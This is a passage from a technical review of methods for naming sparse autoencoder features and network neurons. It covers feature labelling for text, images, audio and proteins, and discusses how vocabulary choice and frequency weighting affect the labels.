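| Complete sentences | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.01 |
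| Invitation to reply | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.58 |
| Apology in verse | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 3.32 |

Neither score selects a feature that is active on every document. Among other features, the difference in shares favors common ones, while the log ratio favors rare ones. Monroe and colleagues found that ranking words by difference in shares put "the" and "to" near the top of their lists, but they counted every occurrence of a word. Here each document counts once, so if a feature is active on 98% of a rival group's documents, the difference is at most 2 percentage points.

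Counting each document once creates a different problem, because a longer answer has more tokens on which a feature might be active. If one chatbot writes much longer answers than the rest, many features could appear more typical of it for that reason alone.

To describe how chatbots differ, Jiang and colleagues relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, then ask a language model to summarise the most significant and interesting ones in at most ten statements. Another model checks every answer against each statement. In a comparison with nine other models on 1,000 prompts, this check confirmed that xAI's Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguities (by 20 percentage points) and invited further interaction (by 46 points). The numerical score determines which features the summarising model receives, but the result also depends on which ones the model selects as interesting.

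They tested the procedure on datasets with known differences. GPT-5 scored each feature label 1 if it matched the real difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The top five features averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. Some labels were only indirectly right. For answers written in an "organized" tone, one leading feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

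Jiang and colleagues name clusters similarly, by comparing the documents inside a cluster with those outside. In one experiment, they clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". This grouped the solutions by how they were written, for example putting together those that use "First" and "Then", whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time.

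To test the names, they asked a language model to assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It returned 75%, 55% and 73% of solutions to their original cluster for the three feature-based clusters, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the three clusters from ordinary embeddings. This tests names more directly than a search score does, because the descriptions are the model's only information about the clusters. But a low percentage could mean either a poor description or a cluster with no clear boundary.

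To find features that occur together, Jiang and colleagues use normalised PMI, which divides the PMI of two features by $-\log p(i,j)$, where $p(i,j)$ is the share of documents that activate both. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when two features are only ever active together, whether that happens in one document or 500. The researchers discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those associations are obvious.

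*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. It trains its autoencoder on word embeddings joined to the probabilities the models gave the words, so the features can reflect differences in performance. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses sparse features to find the images that best distinguish two large collections.

### Topic models built on features

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses features to describe documents and words to describe those features. Its method leaves a trained autoencoder unchanged and learns a list of word probabilities for each feature, so that researchers can read a feature as they would a topic.

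A separate list of probabilities accounts for words that are frequent everywhere, so the features' own lists do not have to. This list serves the same purpose as a stop list, but the program learns it from the texts. In principle, it can also be less strict, since a word such as "court" could have a fairly high probability in the common list and a much higher one in the list for a legal feature.

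An autoencoder usually has far more than 1,000 features, which is too many for a reader to survey and far more than the number of topics in a conventional topic model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* therefore treats features as "topic atoms" and merges them into fewer, broader topics. Merging is the reverse of feature splitting, so a broad topic may need a more general name than any of its features.

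### Matching without names

The large gains from idf in search and matching are only indirect evidence about naming. Yang and colleagues point out that feature names are used to describe matches, not to compute them. Shuffling the names among the features would therefore leave every matching score the same.

A dictionary with less clear features can perform better at search. Park and colleagues showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model succeeded 85.9% of the time for the dictionary with 32 active features per passage and 76.4% for the one with 128. The dictionary with 128 was still better at search, because more features per passage preserve more of the original embedding.

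A match can also draw on hundreds of features, but a name can mention only one or two. This matters little for general databases, where a single feature typically supplied at least half of the similarity in a correct match. For formal mathematics, reaching half took between 15 and 21 features. In one match between Lean 4 and HOL Light, the strongest feature, "floor and rounding operations", supplied only 9% of the similarity. That label is reasonable but leaves out most of what made the two statements similar.

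A reader also can't tell from sensible-looking names whether a match is right. Yang and colleagues drew five random failures from each of ten tasks and sorted the contributing features by type. About 62% were concepts, 16% notation and 5% generic, and the proportions were the same for right answers.

### Errors in the features' own labels

When a feature's label is wrong, every group described by that feature gets a wrong label too. The feature that dominated the unweighted matches is labeled "mathematical or programming notation" on Neuronpedia, but it is active on 99% of Pile tokens, most of which are not notation. It was also the largest contributor to the unweighted match between the two terms for "fee". Idf removed this label only because the feature was common. Even with idf, the top feature for the term "has first name" and its Chinese equivalent was labeled "variable names in programming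 code", so a program that used that label would describe a term about people as a term about software.

A label can also fit a feature in general and still mislead about a particular text. One feature that helped Park and colleagues' system answer "when does the fall start" is labeled "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends". The feature probably responds to "Autumn" both as a season and as a first name, but the part of the label about names is irrelevant to a passage about the calendar.

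The more features a description uses, the more likely it is to include a wrong label. If 10% of the labels in a dictionary were wrong and the errors were independent, a description based on five features would have a 41% chance of including at least one wrong label. Specificity weighting might raise that chance, because it favours rare features, whose labels are often based on fewer examples. Frequency weighting also has a drawback, because it favours frequent features, which Park and colleagues found less interpretable.

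In some methods, bad labels can change the groups themselves as well as their descriptions. Jiang and colleagues choose features for clustering and search by comparing the features' labels with a phrase such as "step by step reasoning", so a relevant feature with a wrong label is left out. When they relabelled all the features using the Pile and a large collection of chatbot conversations, search improved on datasets similar to those texts. This suggests that labels work best on text similar to the examples used to produce them.

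Reading the documents can correct a label that is too vague. In training data for the language model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. That label alone would have been puzzling, but the answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", and tests on new prompts confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to write it.

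## Naming features of images, sound and other data without words

For images, sounds and proteins, both the candidate vocabulary and $p(t)$, the background frequency that specificity scores depend on, have to come from outside the data. A photograph of a courtroom, unlike a text about one, usually doesn't contain the word "court" for a program to count.

### Photographs labelled by hand

Network Dissection, the first method to name image neurons automatically, took its vocabulary from Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled each pixel with concepts such as "dog" or "wheel". As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, the method marks the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% over the whole collection. It then compares these places with the pixels labelled for each concept, and accepts a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04.

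Here $p(t)$ is a real frequency, the share of Broden's pixels that have the label. The IoU cut-off is meant to reject poor matches, but it also works as a stop list by excluding concepts that are too common or too rare. The neuron's active region always covers 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 12.5% or more can't have an IoU above 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, which is the cut-off. If sky filled an eighth of the collection, a neuron that responded only to sky could not get the name "sky". Concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either.

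The counts come from Broden's photographs, which may differ from those the network was trained on. A concept that nobody labelled has no count. A later version replaced the annotators with a segmentation model, a network that marks the objects in an image. This saves labour, but the model can only mark concepts it learned from its own labelled data.

### Word lists scored by CLIP

CLIP-Dissect can combine any list of words with any set of images, because CLIP estimates how well each word fits each picture. It no longer counts anything. If $s(t,x)$ is CLIP's score for word $t$ on image $x$ and $a$ is a constant, the word's probability is

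$$p(t\mid x) = \frac{e^{a\,s(t,x)}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a\,s(t',x)}}$$

The sum includes every word in the list, so adding a word lowers the probability of all the others. For a single image, they all fall by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. But the factor differs between images, and the program estimates $p(t)$ by averaging over the top images of all the neurons in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with one top image each. Neuron A's image shows a seal on a beach, and neuron B's shows holidaymakers on a beach. The word list contains only "seal" and "beach", which get probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on A's image and 0.1 and 0.9 on B's. Someone then adds ten words, such as "parasol" and "sunbathing", that fit B's image as well as "beach" does and don't fit A's at all. The probabilities on B's image fall to 0.01 for "seal" and 0.09 for "beach". The next table gives the weighted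 PMI of each word for neuron A at λ = 0.6, in bits.

| Word list | $p$(seal) | $p$(beach) | Score for "seal" | Score for "beach" | Label for neuron A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.250 | 0.750 | −0.12 | −0.49 | seal |
| Twelve words | 0.205 | 0.345 | 0.05 | 0.18 | beach |

Neuron A's label changes even though both pictures are unchanged and both show a beach. "Beach" now seems less than half as common as before, only because the list has more words about holidays. A real layer has hundreds of neurons, so ten extra words would usually matter less, but $p(t)$ would still depend on which subjects the list covers in detail.

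CLIP-Dissect can even choose a word as a label when the thing it names is missing from the data. Oikarinen and Weng ran it with images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. It still found the right breed for 46 of 118 output neurons that detect dog breeds, and the right species for 22 of 59 that detect birds. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A method based on counting would have given all these names a frequency of zero. This ability is useful, but it also shows that the scores depend little on how often something appears in the images.

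CLIP's associations also affect the labels. In the early layers of one network, CLIP-Dissect named a neuron "zebra" when it probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer. Human annotators also made the second mistake. A third neuron responded to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed. CLIP learned from images paired with text from the web, which probably mentions zebras more often than stripes and seldom mentions white backgrounds.

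### How much the word list matters

Oikarinen and Weng tested how the candidate vocabulary affects the labels given to ResNet-50's output neurons. They changed only the vocabulary, keeping the images and scoring method the same, and again measured each label's similarity to the true class name.

| Candidate vocabulary | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
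| 3,000 most common English words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 most common English words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 most common English words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

Lengthening the word list from 3,000 to 20,000 words raised the similarity by 0.11. With the longest list and the same images, rank reorder and the two versions of weighted PMI all scored between 0.490 and 0.530, so the choice among them mattered less than the choice of list. Cosine similarity scored only 0.282, a larger drop than a short list caused. The images also affected the score, which with 20,000 words was 0.395 on Broden's images and 0.366 on CIFAR-100.

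Restricting labels to a list of common words is a form of frequency weighting, because it excludes every word below some frequency in English before labelling begins. Even with λ set to 1, a list of 3,000 common words will still produce common labels. Broden's concepts did as well as the 3,000 words, perhaps because many of the most common English words don't name anything visible.

The similarity of 0.975 is a ceiling because the list contained all the correct answers and nothing else. 95% of the labels from that list were exact matches, with a similarity of 1, so the other 5% must have averaged about 0.5. Nobody could write such a list for a hidden layer without already knowing what its neurons detect. Part of the gap between 0.526 and 0.975 also comes from the vocabulary rather than the scoring, since a list of single words can't contain "sea lion".

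### Longer and more specialised vocabularies

Many words on a general list never become labels. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect and the 20,000-word list to study how concepts develop from layer to layer in vision transformers, a common type of image network. After they discarded weak matches, only 1,450 different words remained as labels across all their models. They classed 204 of these as abstract words, names or unknown, including "itinerary", "firefox" and "slashdot". These words are common on the web, but that is not a good reason to use them as labels for what a neuron detects.

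In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built a list of 98,619 words by taking the first word of each WordNet synonym set, which reduces overlap between candidates, and adding the 20,000 common words. Their version of CLIP has features that can be active on both images and words, so they ran the whole list through the model and named each feature after the words that activated it most. This method does not use $p(t)$, and common words get no advantage because each word is a single input.

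Qin and colleagues report that the words and images matched well for most features. The highest-scoring word can still be too narrow. One feature responded to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly the names of cities. A person had to infer the better label, "British", from the list. The method also requires a model trained this way. Earlier researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary CLIP found that most features responded only to images or only to text.

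Common words may be too coarse for specialised subjects, however long the list. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, with medical diagnosis and gene studies in mind. Their vocabulary is a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, a reasoning program looks for a class that covers the images that activate the neuron and excludes those that don't. The hierarchy lets the program choose a general class that no annotator wrote down.

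In practice, the program can't use most of the two million classes, because it connects an image to the hierarchy only through objects that people have marked in it, and only when an object's name exactly matches a class name. The score is plain accuracy, so a class that applies to none of the images can score well if the researcher includes enough inactive images.

### What captions leave out

Captions can supply names that are not on any predefined list. In MILAN, $p(t)$ is how likely people are to write a given description, which depends on what they think is worth mentioning.

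Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs. The next table gives the number of photographs that show each of two things, and the number whose captions mention it.

| Term | Active photos that show it | All photos that show it | Active captions that mention it | All captions that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 100 | 5,000 | 10 | 200 |
| aeroplane | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Frequency weighting would choose "sky" based on what the photographs show, since sky is in all the active ones. With captions it would choose "aeroplane", which appears in 40% of the active photographs' captions, compared with 10% for "sky". Using captions also raises the PMI of "sky" from 1 bit to 2.3 bits. Caption writers who leave out the obvious are already weighting by specificity, so a researcher who adds a penalty for common terms may be applying that weighting twice.

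Captions can also be too vague. Kopf and colleagues, who test labels by generating pictures from them, found that MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". On hidden neurons from six networks, its average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. They point out that image generators have trouble with abstract descriptions, which probably lowered MILAN's scores. Even a correct label such as "white areas" could therefore fail this test. All the methods they compared also scored lower in the early layers of one network, where the patterns may be hard to put into words.

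### Sounds

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 6,144 features on each layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. They then looked for names in several vocabularies, and found things with each one that they missed with another.

The first vocabulary consisted of the labels that came with their recordings. For each label, they looked for a feature that separated the matching recordings from the rest, and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best feature for whispered speech scored 0.6. They also found features for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but none that reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. Because this search starts from the labels, it misses any feature that matches none of them.

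Features that respond to phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, were labeled by frequency alone. A feature was named after a phoneme if that phoneme occurred in more than half of the moments when the feature was active. This method is safer for phonemes than for words. A snippet of text can contain dozens of words, so "the" can appear in most of a feature's snippets just because it is common. This can't happen with a phoneme, because each moment of speech has only one and no phoneme takes up half of ordinary speech.

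On new recordings, at least one active feature was labeled with the correct phoneme in 92% of moments for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because the dictionaries allow about 50 active features at a time, so each moment can have many guesses, and wrong guesses don't lower the score.

To get a more open vocabulary, Aparin and colleagues joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips. A captioning model described each clip, and a language model combined the captions into a name. This produced labels that the recordings lacked, such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing". But a feature that responded to the sound "ba" got the label "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and other non-speech sounds, and its captions left out phonetic detail, so no choice of λ could have recovered "ba".

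*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that models that interpret audio can't yet describe features as reliably as language models describe patterns in text. It therefore relates the features to measurable properties of sound: pitch, loudness and an approximate measure of timbre. These measurements don't require a vocabulary or background frequencies, but they can't identify a sound as a guitar.

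### Proteins and expert annotations

Biologists have a better vocabulary in the annotations of Swiss-Prot, a database where experts record what is known about proteins, from single active sites to whole domains (sections with their own structure or function). *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls Swiss-Prot the gold standard. A protein model processes a protein as a string of amino acids, much as a language model processes tokens, so a program can compare a feature's activations with the annotations position by position.

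In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a dictionary of 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the protein model ESM-2 and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. They left out concepts with too few examples, which guards against chance matches with rare ones.

Ordinary F1 can be low even for a feature that is active only in one kind of protein domain. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else in the test proteins. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature is active on only 1.1% of their positions, and its F1 would be 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count the share of domains in which the feature is active at least once, which raises the F1 to 1.

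This correction removes most of the penalty for a label that is too broad, as long as the feature is active somewhere in each domain. In text, a feature that responded only to the word "verdict" could get the name "court judgments" if every judgment contained the word once. A biologist can learn from the recombinase feature's name which proteins activate it, but not which two positions matter. Simon and Zou also found three features that respond to different parts of the binding site in kinases, a family of enzymes, and a name that covers the whole site could not distinguish them.

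The names can also be too narrow. Three features matched the beta barrels (barrel-shaped structures) of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family. The other two respond to beta barrels more generally, but their scores still pass the 0.5 cut-off for the narrower name.

Even with this generous score, at most 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, which leaves about 75% unnamed in the best layer. Simon and Zou say that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. Individual neurons had far fewer matches, at most 46 in a layer.

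A newer study with a vocabulary more than twenty times as large left an even higher share of features unnamed. *RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to fold proteins, compares a dictionary of 16,384 features with 9,276 concepts from Swiss-Prot annotations. Only 13.7% of the features that are ever active pass its rule for a label, leaving 86.3% unnamed. In an untrained dictionary, 1.1% pass, which roughly indicates how many matches arise without learning. The two studies use different models and rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the larger vocabulary clearly did not solve the problem.

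Some of the unnamed features may have a perfectly good name that the database fails to record. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on one protein without that annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. Yet the comparison had counted this as an error. If a feature is active on every real example of a concept and nothing else, but annotators have recorded only a share $q$ of the examples, its F1 is

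$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

This is 0.5 when $q$ is one third. A perfect feature would therefore go unnamed if experts had annotated fewer than a third of the real examples. *RumiFold* treats its scores as lower bounds for the same reason. In both studies, the frequency of a concept partly reflects how thoroughly biologists have studied it.

Protein researchers also have a counterpart to idf. *ProtSAE* (2025) evaluates predictions of protein function with a measure that weights the classes of the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of protein functions, by their information content, so that specific classes count for more than general ones. It uses ordinary F1 to match features with concepts. The information-content weights could help choose between a broad and a narrow label, but they would depend on the same incomplete annotations.

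Language models can name features that don't match any concept in the Swiss-Prot database. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about 40 proteins with different levels of activation and asked it to describe what activated the feature. When Claude used its descriptions to predict activations on other proteins, the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. The accuracy of a description was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so many features without a match may still have a describable meaning.

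In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in the dictionary and sorted them into 14 categories, including 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function. The 13.7% in *RumiFold* is lower largely because a comparison with a database can end without a match, while a language model asked for a description will nearly always write one. Without a test like the one Simon and Zou ran, a complete set of labels is weak evidence that all the features are meaningful.

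### When no term fits

A program can leave a unit unnamed if its best label scores too low. To choose a cut-off for CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng had two people rate how well labels matched the ten images that activated each neuron most. A match counted as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0, and the average rating was 0.655. The researchers set the cut-off at a score of 0.16, the lowest at which the remaining labels had an average rating of at least 0.75. About 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another met the cut-off.

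The labels below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so the cut-off removes many that people found at least partly right. That may be acceptable if a user would otherwise trust every label equally. The same cut-off value can't be reused in another project, because a soft weighted PMI score depends on the word list and the images.

Dorszewski and colleagues therefore set a separate cut-off for each layer, at the average score of its neurons. This kept about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in a typical vision transformer layer, or just over 40%. Separate cut-offs make layers easier to compare, but they can't show whether one layer's neurons are harder to name than another's, because more than half of a layer's labels could fall below its average even if all of them were excellent.

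Some researchers filter the units before naming them. *AR&D* (2026), a method for models that process audio, first scores how consistently each feature responds to one kind of sound. It then names only the features that score well, by summarising captions of their most representative clips. This avoids giving a single name to a feature that responds to several kinds of sound, but the captions can still produce a bad name for a consistent feature.

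Compositional Explanations extends Network Dissection by searching for logical combinations of Broden's concepts to use as labels. Joining two terms with "or" can't lower recall, and adding "and not" can raise precision by removing false positives. But Oikarinen and Weng found that labeling five layers of ResNet-50 this way took more than 14 hours, compared with four minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

One search for two-word phrases paired only the 100 best single words for each neuron, which gave 4,950 pairs, because testing every pair from the full list of 20,000 words would have meant about 200 million candidates. The smaller search misses a good phrase if neither word does well alone. A larger search would find more phrases that fit a small set of examples by chance.

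A researcher can also show examples instead of words. For sounds, Aparin and colleagues averaged the spectrograms (pictures of pitch and loudness over time) around the moments when a feature was most active. In this way they found one feature that marks the beginning of speech and another that marks the end. For images, researchers usually show a row of the examples that activate the feature most.

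Showing examples instead of words avoids the borrowed vocabulary, but the reader then has to decide whether a common property or a distinctive one matters. A row of the five top images can also mislead, with or without a label, because it would not show how a neuron responds to images further down the ranking. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels for the clearest neurons tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, only loosely related to the label. The difference was smaller for simple properties such as colours.
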